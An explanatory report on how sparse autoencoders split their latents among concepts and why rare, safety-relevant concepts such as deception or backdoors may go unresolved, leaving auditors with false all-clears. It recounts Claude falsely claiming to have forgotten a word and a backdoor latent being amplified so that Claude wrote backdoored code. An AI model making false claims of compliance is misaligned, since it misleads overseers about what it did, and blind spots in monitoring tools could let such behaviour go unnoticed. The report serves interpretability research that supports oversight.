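# How sparse dictionaries divide their capacity, and whether rare safety-relevant concepts get a share

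## What is a sparse dictionary, and when does it resolve a concept?

A sparse dictionary is a long list of directions learned from a neural network's internal activity. Researchers use it to interpret that activity by expressing each momentary state of the network as a weighted sum of a few directions. They hope that each direction will stand for one thing a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a bug in a computer program. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) fitted SAEs to a language model with a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then applied them to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) applied them to OpenAI's GPT-4.

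### Activations and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, the activations. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running list called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were both trained on activations from the residual stream. A list of *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. "Concept" here means anything the model represents, whether or not people have a word for it. Papers often call this a "feature".

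Most neurons, the individual numbers in the list, do not stand for a single concept. In their one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. That space also has to hold abstract ideas.

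Overlap works because most concepts are absent most of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two unrelated concepts, each present on a share *p* of tokens, are stored in a single number. The first concept adds +1 when it is present, and the second adds −1. A positive number then means the first concept, a negative number the second, and zero neither. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens on a share *p*² of tokens. If *p* is one in a thousand, that is one token in a million, whereas storing only one of the concepts would cause an error on one token in a thousand. Two dimensions can hold three concepts in much the same way, with directions 120 degrees apart. Any one of them can be recovered exactly when it occurs alone, but if all three occur with equal strength, they cancel and the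 result is the same as if none were present.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several things for other reasons, and sparse dictionaries can return interpretable directions even from a network without superposition. Also, not every concept is a single straight direction. But the hypothesis explains why researchers would look for many more directions than there are neurons.

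### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes the activations on one token, written **x**, and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary. The entries are the latents, and their number *N* is the dictionary's width. The strength of latent *i* is

*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *c*ᵢ)

where **w**ᵢ and *c*ᵢ are numbers fixed in training and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A latent whose strength is above zero "fires". The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the latents' directions **d**ᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant **b**:

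**x̂** = **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers over billions of tokens to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = average over tokens of [ ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) ]

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the latents that fire, and λ sets its weight. Without a penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents on every token, and none of them would need to mean anything. Total strength stands in for a more natural penalty, the number of firing latents, because a count changes in jumps and gives the training method no slope to follow. The directions **d**ᵢ must have a fixed length, or the penalty must include their length. Otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking the strengths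 and stretching the directions to compensate, without making anything sparser.

This formula has no term for whether a latent makes sense to a person, or for whether the concept behind it matters. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they minimise a proxy, because low loss tends to go with readable latents and they had no better target. For the same reason, Shi and colleagues follow the practice of calling the units "latents" and not "features". The researcher still has to establish whether a unit matches something in the model.

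### Two budgets

A sparse dictionary is limited by both its width *N*, the total number of latents, and L0, the number of latents that fire on a single token. In the SAE above, λ controls L0 indirectly. Gao and colleagues set L0 directly. Their TopK dictionaries keep the *k* strongest latents on each token, set the rest to zero, and train on the reconstruction error alone.

A dictionary's width, *N*, is far larger than the number of latents that fire on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token. In the largest, that is fewer than one latent in a hundred thousand. The firing budget resets with every token, so a latent for an obscure mineral uses none of it on tokens where it doesn't fire. But the latent permanently takes up one of the *N* places in the dictionary,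 however rarely it fires. Concepts compete for the firing budget only when they occur on the same token, whereas all the concepts in the model compete for width, which is the main subject of this report.

A dictionary's nominal width overstates its usable capacity, because some latents, called dead latents, stop firing during training and never recover. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of their smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, so the "34 million" dictionary had only about 12 million alive latents. Much of this is a training problem that better methods can reduce. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents without preventive measures. When they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead latents to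 reconstruct the remaining error, only 7% of a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 was dead. That left about 15 million alive latents, more than in Templeton and colleagues' 34-million-latent dictionary.

The usual test for dead latents can miscount those that represent rare concepts. A latent for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens will probably not fire in a sample of 10 million, so the test will count it as dead. Barez and colleagues mention a much stricter cut-off, a firing rate below 0.01%, and note that it should vary with the case. Applied without adjustment, it would count a working latent as dead if its concept occurred less than once in ten thousand tokens.

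Some of a larger dictionary's extra width goes to dividing concepts that a smaller one already covered. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues first described it with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for such text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three: one fired mostly on the letters, another mostly on the digits, and the third on base64 that encoded readable text. At 16,384 there were many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco latent in a dictionary of 1 million became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Splitting can also leave the general concept without a latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits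 into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

Still, larger dictionaries also have latents for concepts that smaller ones miss. Near the same San Francisco latent, the two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and the smallest had no similar ones.

### What it means to resolve a concept

A dictionary resolves a concept when one of its latents fires specifically on that concept. Templeton and colleagues had to decide how specific a latent must be. They gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Claude describe what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any description singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely have passed, but "Mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman"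 would have failed.

That boundary is slightly arbitrary, and the test checks only that the latent is about Feynman, not that it fires every time Feynman comes up, which the same researchers found much harder to measure. Gao and colleagues instead measured how well the best single latent could predict the label in each of 61 sets of labelled examples. By their measure, a concept can be more or less resolved. A yes-or-no definition is a simplification, but it makes resolved concepts easier to count.

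A model can represent a concept that the dictionary has not resolved. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough on request and name dozens of streets in many of them, yet even the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Researchers can often confirm that a concept is present in the activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that any latent corresponds to it or that the model uses it. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, because a linear probe can miss information in superposition. In the example of two concepts in one number, the best linear readout recovers only half the variation in each, however rare they are.

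The second weaker fact is that several broader latents together carry the information. Templeton and colleagues imagine a dictionary with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state". The first also fires on Chicago and the second on Albany. Both fire on New York City, and on Buffalo if one counts it as large, so the combination is a little less specific than a dedicated latent would be. The decoder can still rebuild the activations quite well from the pair, so adding a latent for New York City alone would lower the loss only slightly.

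The pair may give nearly as low a loss as a dedicated latent, but it is harder for a person to find. Someone who reads through the latents one at a time will not come across New York City, and searching the pairs instead would mean checking about half a trillion of them in a dictionary of a million latents.

Sometimes even the broader latents don't help much. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a test of SAEs for image models on a standard collection of labelled bird photographs. When the researchers used the SAE to retrieve four images for the label "purple underparts", none showed a bird with that trait. They attribute this to the trait being too rare in the collection for training to produce a latent for it.

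A concept's rarity is only one possible reason that a search for its latent finds nothing. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the cause may also be the part of the model under study, the limits built into the dictionary, the training data, or the encoder. They warn in particular against taking an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

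### Why an unresolved concept matters to an auditor

An auditor here is someone who examines a model for dangerous knowledge, aims or behaviour, using a dictionary as one tool among several. Auditors are mainly interested in safety-relevant concepts, which are those plausibly linked to some way the model could do harm, such as deception, harmful requests and backdoors in code. Templeton and colleagues found latents for all of these, as well as for scam emails, biological weapons and biding one's time. When they forced the backdoor latent to fire strongly, Claude wrote code with a backdoor in it. They also cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of such latents. A model needs some representation of lying to follow the plot of a novel, and can have one without telling lies, so an auditor wants to know when the latent fires.

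Behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, but Barez and colleagues note that such tests cannot show that it lacks one, and they may miss an intention that never appears in the output. A sparse dictionary seems to offer a way around these limits, because an auditor could run the model, list the latents that fire, and look for anything alarming.

An empty list can mean that the concept played no part in what the model was doing, or that it did but the dictionary has no latent for it. An unresolved concept can therefore produce a false all-clear. An auditor who already suspects a particular concept can train a probe for it, but one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it can reveal things nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues once asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have complied. They noticed that a latent for inner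 conflict was active just before the reply. When they increased its activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not really forget. They say they might not have predicted that latent in advance, and if the dictionary had lacked it, they would have had little reason to look for inner conflict.

Nobody knows how many latents we would have to add to a dictionary to give every concept one. Researchers choose the dictionary's width before training, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model contains. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were short by orders of magnitude. They expected that getting all the features, across all the layers, would take much more computing power than training the model itself had. For now, any dictionary has fewer latents than the model has concepts, so the question is which concepts get one.

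## How does the training loss divide latents among concepts?

A latent goes to the concept where it lowers the average loss most. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) turned this idea into a calculation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They adapted it from Brill (2024), *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which analyzes how a neural network of limited size should divide its capacity among the subtasks in its training data. They replaced the units of capacity with latents and the subtasks with concepts.

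### From one loss to a sum over concepts

The starting assumption is that the activations on a token are a sum of contributions, one from each concept present. Each concept has its own subspace, the set of directions in which its contribution can lie. A simple concept needs only one direction, while a concept such as colour may need several.

They then assume that each latent fires only when one particular concept is present, that its direction lies inside that concept's subspace, and that the subspaces of different concepts are at right angles.

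The loss on a token then splits into separate parts. Because the subspaces are at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem applies, and the squared reconstruction error is the sum of the squared errors on each concept. The sparsity penalty is already a sum over latents, and every latent belongs to one concept. So if a token contains two concepts, its loss is what the first would have cost alone plus what the second would have cost alone. Concept *i* is present on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens, which gives

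average loss = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ), where Σᵢ *n*ᵢ = *N*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of latents that serve concept *i*, and *N* is the dictionary's width. The concept's loss curve, *L*ᵢ(*n*), is the loss that remains on tokens where the concept is present when it has the best possible *n* latents. Training a dictionary then reduces to choosing how many of the *N* latents each concept gets.

The assumption about right angles cannot hold exactly under superposition, because a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. But a space of thousands of dimensions has room for many more than *d* directions that are nearly at right angles, so the split may still be roughly correct. Michaud and colleagues accept this inaccuracy for convenience. They also acknowledge that their assumptions fail under absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a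 broader one on some inputs.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) give direct evidence in *SynthSAEBench* against the idea that each latent serves one concept. They generated artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts and trained dictionaries of 4,096 latents on them. They argue that when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are concepts, blending several concepts into one latent lowers its squared error. They scored latents as detectors of their best-matching concepts, with 1 for a perfect detector. The best type of dictionary reached about 0.88, while linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.97. So where the allocation model gives a concept no latents, a real dictionary may give it a small part in a latent that mainly represents something else.

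### Where the next latent goes

Suppose concept *i* already has *n*ᵢ latents. One more would lower the average loss by

*p*ᵢ [*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ) − *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ + 1)]

The next latent should go to the concept where it would lower the loss most. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one concept to another can't lower the loss, so the last latent on every concept reduces the loss by about the same amount. Brill states the same condition for neural networks and adds that this amount must also match the reduction from giving a first unit to the most frequent subtask that has none.

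The rule requires diminishing returns, meaning that each further latent on a concept helps less than the one before. If a concept needed two latents before either helped, the rule could wrongly give it none, because it counts only the benefit of the next latent. The rule also describes the best allocation, which training may not reach, since it adjusts all the latents at once from a random start.

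A concept's weight in the training loss depends on its strength as well as its frequency. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) show in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that when concepts are sparse enough to occur mostly alone, the reconstruction error is close to a weighted sum over concepts. Each concept's weight is the probability that it occurs alone, multiplied by its mean squared activation when present. Doubling a concept's strength therefore has the same effect as making it four times as frequent. A concept that occurs once per million tokens would need activations a hundred times as strong to match one that occurs 10,000 times per million.

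A sparsity penalty on total strength further disadvantages weak concepts. If a concept has a single direction and always occurs with strength *a*, giving it a latent lowers the loss on each token where it occurs by (*a* − λ/2)², where λ is the weight of the penalty. If *a* is no more than λ/2, a latent would add at least as much to the penalty as it reduced the error, so the concept would get none, however common it was. In Michaud and colleagues' formula, these effects of strength are part of the loss curve *L*ᵢ.

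### When one latent is enough

In the simplest case, each concept has a single direction and is either absent or present at strength 1. A concept without a latent adds 1 to the loss each time it occurs. One latent can reconstruct the concept, leaving only the penalty λ, and a second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent therefore lowers the expected loss by *p*ᵢ(1 − λ), where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the concept occurs, so the best dictionary of *N* latents has one for each of the *N* most frequent concepts.

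How the total loss falls as dictionaries grow depends on how the frequencies are distributed. Michaud and colleagues number the concepts from most to least frequent and assume that *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), with α above zero. Frequencies fall faster when α is larger. The part of the loss that more latents could remove then falls as *N*^−α. With α = 0.5, for instance, a dictionary has to be four times as wide to halve that part of the loss.

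*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) relies on this all-or-nothing rule. It trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the 16,384 artificial concepts of SynthSAEBench and assumes that the dictionaries learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent concepts.

That assumption looks optimistic given the results of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations from 3,200 concepts, each with a single direction, and trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents, enough for one per concept. The concepts' frequencies ranged from about 3 per million samples to about 6 per hundred. Three of the four types of dictionary recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most frequent, as the rule predicts, but the dictionaries recovered far fewer concepts than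 it predicts.

Concept frequency cannot explain the whole shortfall. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 concepts equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3. BatchTopK still explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations, so training had found other directions that reconstructed them fairly well. The test was hard because it had 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, but a ratio of 32 latents per dimension is common in practice.

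### When more latents keep helping

The allocation changes a great deal if a concept can use more than one latent. Suppose concepts A, B, C and D occur 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 1 times per million tokens. If each needed only one latent, a dictionary of four would cover them all. Suppose instead that each has the loss curve *L*(*n*) = 1/(*n* + 1), so its loss is 1 with no latents, 1/2 with one and 1/3 with two.

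Going from *n* latents to *n* + 1 now saves 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) each time the concept occurs. Per million tokens, A's first latent saves 5,000, its second about 1,667 and its third about 833. B's first saves only 500, so A gets three latents before B gets any. Continuing in this way gives the following allocations:

| Width *N* | A | B | C | D | Loss per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
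| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1,545 |
| 100 | 72 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 196 |
| 198 | 140 | 44 | 13 | 1 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 703 | 222 | 69 | 6 | 20 |

When the dictionary has 100 latents, D gets none. A's 72nd latent lowers the loss by about 1.9 per million tokens, and D's first would lower it by 0.5. Moving that latent from A to D would therefore raise the total loss by 1.4, or 0.7%. The increase is small and the dictionary would cover another concept, but the training objective depends only on the loss, so the best dictionary leaves D out. D gets its first latent only when the dictionary reaches 198 latents, 140 of which go to A.

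In the widest dictionary in the table, concept A is a hundred times as common as concept C but has only about ten times as many latents. More common concepts get more latents, but less than in proportion to their frequency.

The exact relation depends on how quickly the loss curve flattens. Michaud and colleagues take *L*(*n*) = *n*^−β for every concept. A large β means that the first few latents do nearly all the work, and a small β means that the loss keeps creeping down as latents are added. (The curve in the example behaves like β = 1 once *n* is large.) The value of one more latent on concept *i* is then roughly β *p*ᵢ *n*ᵢ^−(1+β). Setting this equal for all concepts gives

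*n*ᵢ ∝ *p*ᵢ^(1/(1+β))

With β = 1, the number of latents a concept gets grows as the square root of its frequency, so a concept a hundred times as common gets ten times as many. It gets 2.5 times as many if β is 4, and 80 times as many, which is close to proportional, if β is 0.05.

### Two regimes

With the assumed frequencies, this formula makes *n*ᵢ proportional to *i*^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β). The dictionary covers concepts until *n*ᵢ falls to about one latent. How far down the list that happens depends on whether α or β is larger.

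If α is below β, then γ is below 1 and the latents spread far down the list. Doubling the width eventually doubles the number of concepts found, and the loss falls as *N*^−α, just as in the all-or-nothing case. But not every latent finds a new concept. Brill's equations imply that the number of concepts found per latent settles at (β − α)/(1 + β). With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the dictionary finds one concept for every four latents.

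If β is below α, then γ is above 1 and the most frequent concepts keep a fixed share of the latents no matter how wide the dictionary becomes. The number of concepts found grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)), and the loss falls as *N*^−β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, each tenfold increase in width finds only about five times as many concepts, which halves the number found per latent.

A single concept can take up most of a dictionary's latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated the allocation with α = 0.5, giving the most frequent concept a gradual loss curve and making all the others all-or-nothing. When β was much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because about 97 million latents went to the most frequent one. If that concept had also been all-or-nothing, the same dictionary would have found 100 million concepts.

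Brill's theory places neural networks on the border between the two regimes. In that theory, α = 1 follows from a statistical model of high-dimensional data, and the quantity corresponding to β is also 1 for ReLU networks. Neither value carries over to sparse dictionaries, where β depends on the shape of the concepts.

### How a concept can use up thousands of latents

The concepts most likely to have a gradual loss curve are concept manifolds, which vary continuously in several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found several in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week lie along smooth curves or surfaces, where neighbouring points have similar meanings. When the researchers moved the activations along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday,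 the model's output also changed smoothly.

A circle is the simplest case. Four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on it exactly. But a point halfway between two of them needs both, each at a strength of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. A latent aimed straight at the point would need a strength of 1. With an ideal encoder, the total averaged over the circle is 1.27 with four latents and 1.05 with eight. The extra latents therefore lower the sparsity penalty even though the reconstruction was already perfect.

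When Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the latents spread out around it, each firing on its own arc. The researchers call this tiling. Adding latents kept lowering the loss until there were dozens.

With λ = 0.1, going from four latents to eight reduces the loss by only about 0.02 each time the circle is present, or 0.005 per extra latent. The first latent on an all-or-nothing concept reduces the loss by about 0.9 each time that concept is present. Training will therefore assign the extra latents to the circle rather than to any all-or-nothing concept that is more than about two hundred times rarer. This condition is easily met in a language model, where some concepts are many thousands of times as common as others.

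Higher-dimensional spheres have room for far more latents. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with β at roughly 0.05. If real concepts behaved like these spheres, most of a dictionary's latents would go to common concepts for almost any positive α.

On these spheres, however, the concept always has the same intensity, because every point is equally far from the centre. When the researchers let that distance vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped. The loss levelled off at about 2*d* latents for a concept of *d* dimensions, enough for two latents per dimension, one pointing each way. The same happened with JumpReLU SAEs, in which a latent fires only above a threshold set in training. Real concepts vary in intensity, so Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument against the worry about manifolds.

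The encoder may cause the early levelling-off. To fire on only a small patch of the sphere, a latent needs a threshold high enough to stop it firing elsewhere. A threshold that works for a weak activation is too low for one four times as strong, so the latent would fire on a much larger patch.

This explanation fits *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026), which studies the best possible dictionaries with no limits on the encoder. If such a dictionary is wide enough, every ray of data gets its own latent. A ray is a single direction at any strength, so variation in intensity would not stop the splitting. The mathematical guarantee requires a width of about half the square of the number of data points, far beyond any real dictionary. But it suggests that the loss alone does not stop tiling early, and that dictionaries with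 more powerful encoders might tile concepts that ordinary SAEs do not.

### Which regime are real dictionaries in?

Michaud and colleagues could not settle this because they knew neither α nor β for a real model. To estimate α, they used two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked each dictionary's latents by firing frequency and measured how fast the frequency falls between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slope was −0.74 for the dictionary of about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one of about 32,000.

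Michaud and colleagues read these slopes as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7, but their formula gives different values. If *p*ᵢ is proportional to *i*^−(1+α), the slope is −(1 + α), so α is between −0.43 and −0.26. The model excludes a negative α because the frequencies of an infinite list of concepts would then add up to infinity. Taken at face value over the measured range, such a gentle slope would favour the regime in which discovery keeps pace with width. But the slope could be steeper further down the list. Latents are also not the same as concepts, and Michaud and colleagues note that absorption or tiling could distort the comparison.

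Their other estimate of α comes from how fast language models themselves improve with size. If a model's concepts are also the units of what it learns, published results imply an α of 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. They call this approach highly speculative.

The researchers also looked for tiling directly. If many latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring latents should point in almost the same direction. In dictionaries for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, very few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 of these latents, and in the one the researchers examined further, the close neighbour was always dead. Many of the surviving latents fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile something there and then left one latent in each pair dead. In an image model, a larger share of latents had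 close neighbours, but these could be duplicates.

Later work shows that tiling does occur in language models. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. Reconstruction kept improving as they used more latents, well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. On the manifold for years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. They call this dilution, because the latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

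These results are evidence against the idea that real manifolds stop at a minimal set of latents. But the dictionaries came in only two widths, so the results do not show that latents accumulate without limit. In tests on artificial manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues also found that a compact group of latents was most likely when about four could fire at once, and that dilution set in when the number was much higher. A concept's loss curve therefore depends partly on the dictionary's settings.

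Another approach is to measure how the total loss falls with width. In the allocation model, the loss falls as a power of the width *N*, and the exponent is the smaller of α and β. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues' results give an exponent of about 0.18 when 50 latents fire per token. That figure alone is compatible with either regime. If α were 0.5 or more, β would have to be the smaller exponent, and common concepts would take most of the latents. If α were 0.18, the number of concepts discovered would grow in step with width.

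Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, measured this exponent in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 dictionaries from Gemma Scope. It varied considerably between layers and was low in the middle ones. The shape of the activations predicted it better than layer depth did. Extra width helped less where the activations were more curved or varied along more independent dimensions. The researchers then trained dictionaries on 150 artificial manifolds, varying curvature and the number of dimensions separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how fast the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained in the widest dictionary.

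The fact that shape predicts the exponent is some evidence that the loss curves of manifolds matter in practice, since there would be no obvious reason for it to do so if frequencies alone set the exponent. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the shape of all the activations in a layer together, not of single concepts. They also attribute much of the link with curvature to error that extra width barely reduces. Such error makes the exponent look smaller than it is, even if few latents are tiling a manifold.

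The most direct way to see what extra width adds is to compare the latents of a small dictionary with those of a larger one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) inserts latents from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and checks whether the reconstruction improves. It tended to improve when the inserted latents were unlike any in the smaller dictionary, so these latents carried information the smaller one had missed. Latents that closely resembled existing ones tended to make the reconstruction worse unless they replaced their counterparts, and they seem largely to describe the same things more sparsely. To tell the two regimes apart, researchers would need to track how the proportion of new concepts changes as dictionaries grow.

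## How rare must a concept be before a dictionary misses it?

Templeton and colleagues found that, in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was about one divided by the dictionary's number of alive latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million alive latents, so a concept had an even chance if it appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens.

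### The threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with fairly unambiguous one-word names, ranging from common to very rare in text. As with Richard Feynman, a human judge read Claude's explanations of the five latents that fired most strongly and decided whether any of them singled out the concept. To estimate each concept's frequency, the researchers searched text similar to the dictionaries' training data for its name with a space on either side.

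Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, while those that appear rarely or not at all lacked one. The chance of having a latent rose with the logarithm of frequency along an S-shaped curve. The threshold frequency, where this curve passes 50%, was similar in all four categories.

For each dictionary, the threshold was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. This is just under one in 1 million tokens for the smallest dictionary, one in 2.7 million for the middle one and one in 12 million for the largest. The count must exclude dead latents, because using the largest dictionary's full 34 million latents would give a threshold almost three times too low. Multiplying each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide.

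Since the curve is gradual, some concepts above the threshold have no latent and some below it do. A concept's weight in the loss depends on how strongly the model represents it as well as on its frequency. The test can also report a concept as missing when the dictionary has a latent for it. Up to about 300 latents fire on a typical token, and a latent that is specific to the concept but only the sixth strongest would not count.

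Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, a common regularity in which the *n*th most frequent item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. The millionth item is therefore about ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. If a dictionary resolves concepts in order of frequency, as the simplest allocation model predicts, one with ten times as many latents would resolve concepts ten times rarer.

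We can't tell from the threshold how many latents go to common concepts. In the allocation model, the threshold falls as *N*^−(1+*m*), where *m* is the smaller of α and β, so a threshold proportional to 1/*N* implies that *m* is close to zero. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues' results gave an exponent of about 0.18. If *m* had that value for Claude, the threshold would have fallen 18-fold between the smallest and largest dictionaries, instead of 11-fold. The curves coincide only roughly, so they can hardly exclude such a difference, and they don't show whether α or β is smaller.

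The largest dictionary lacked latents for about 40% of the London boroughs. Claude could name them all, so the latents weren't missing because it didn't know the boroughs. But the dictionary covered only the middle layer, which may not have a separate direction for every borough Claude can name.

### From 12 million latents to a billion

If the frequency threshold stays inversely proportional to the number of alive latents, a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues make this order-of-magnitude estimate, which extends the measured trend by a factor of more than eighty.

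A dictionary with a billion latents would be enormous. Each latent needs an encoder direction and a decoder direction, both as long as the activation vector. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model whose residual stream has 2,304 numbers per token, the dictionary for a single layer would contain about 4.6 trillion numbers, more than a thousand times as many as the model itself.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah reached a similar scale by a different argument. The largest Claude dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also had knowledge of small coffee shops and could answer questions about street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggests that there are at least a hundred times as many concepts as the dictionary had captured, or more than a billion, each correspondingly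 rarer.

Olah compares rare concepts to dark matter because they may be the vast majority of concepts and yet be invisible to current methods. He thinks it may be effectively impossible to resolve concepts below some frequency without a large gain in efficiency. He also calls rare concepts less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if the goal is to account for most of what a model does, but an auditor may care a great deal about something that happens once in a billion tokens.

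The figure of a billion applies to a latent that represents the concept and nothing else. As with New York City, a much smaller dictionary may represent the same information through a combination of broader latents.

### What the word counts leave out

The threshold relates latents to how often a word appears, which can differ a good deal from how often the concept does. Templeton and colleagues point out that a search for "lead" finds the verb as well as the metal. The search also misses names followed by a comma or a full stop, because it requires a space on each side, and it doesn't find plurals or translations. Yet many of Claude's latents fire on the same concept in several languages, and some fire on descriptions of it that never name it.

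Most of the chosen words have few other meanings, so the search probably undercounts their concepts more than it overcounts them. If so, the concepts at the threshold are more common than the search suggests, and a dictionary needs more latents to resolve a concept of a given true frequency than the one-over-*N* rule implies.

The test also used only concepts with one-word names, which many of the concepts that interest an auditor lack. A character in a story can bide his time for a whole chapter without the text using that phrase, and counting the word "deception" would miss most deceptions. Placing such concepts on the curve requires another way to count them. Even then, they might follow a different curve, because the model may represent an abstract idea more weakly than a fruit or spread it over more directions.

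Claude and its dictionaries learned from very similar mixtures of text, so a word that was rare for the dictionary was also rare for the model. When a dictionary has no feature for a rare concept, the model may have learned the concept poorly, or it may have learned it well and the dictionary missed it. Templeton and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the frequency in each training set contributes. The difference matters because an auditor can change the dictionary's training data but usually cannot retrain the model.

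### No room, or too little signal

Even when a model represents a concept clearly, a dictionary can miss it for two reasons. The dictionary may have too few latents, so that each one lowers the loss more by representing its current concept than it would by representing the missing one. Or a latent for the concept would be worth having, but training produces too little signal to form one. Adding latents helps with the first problem, but the second requires more data or a better training method, and the extra latents may die.

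Templeton and colleagues consider how much data a wider dictionary needs. If learning a concept requires a fixed number of occurrences, and the frequency threshold is inversely proportional to the number of latents, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it grows as the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 7,000 times as much compute.

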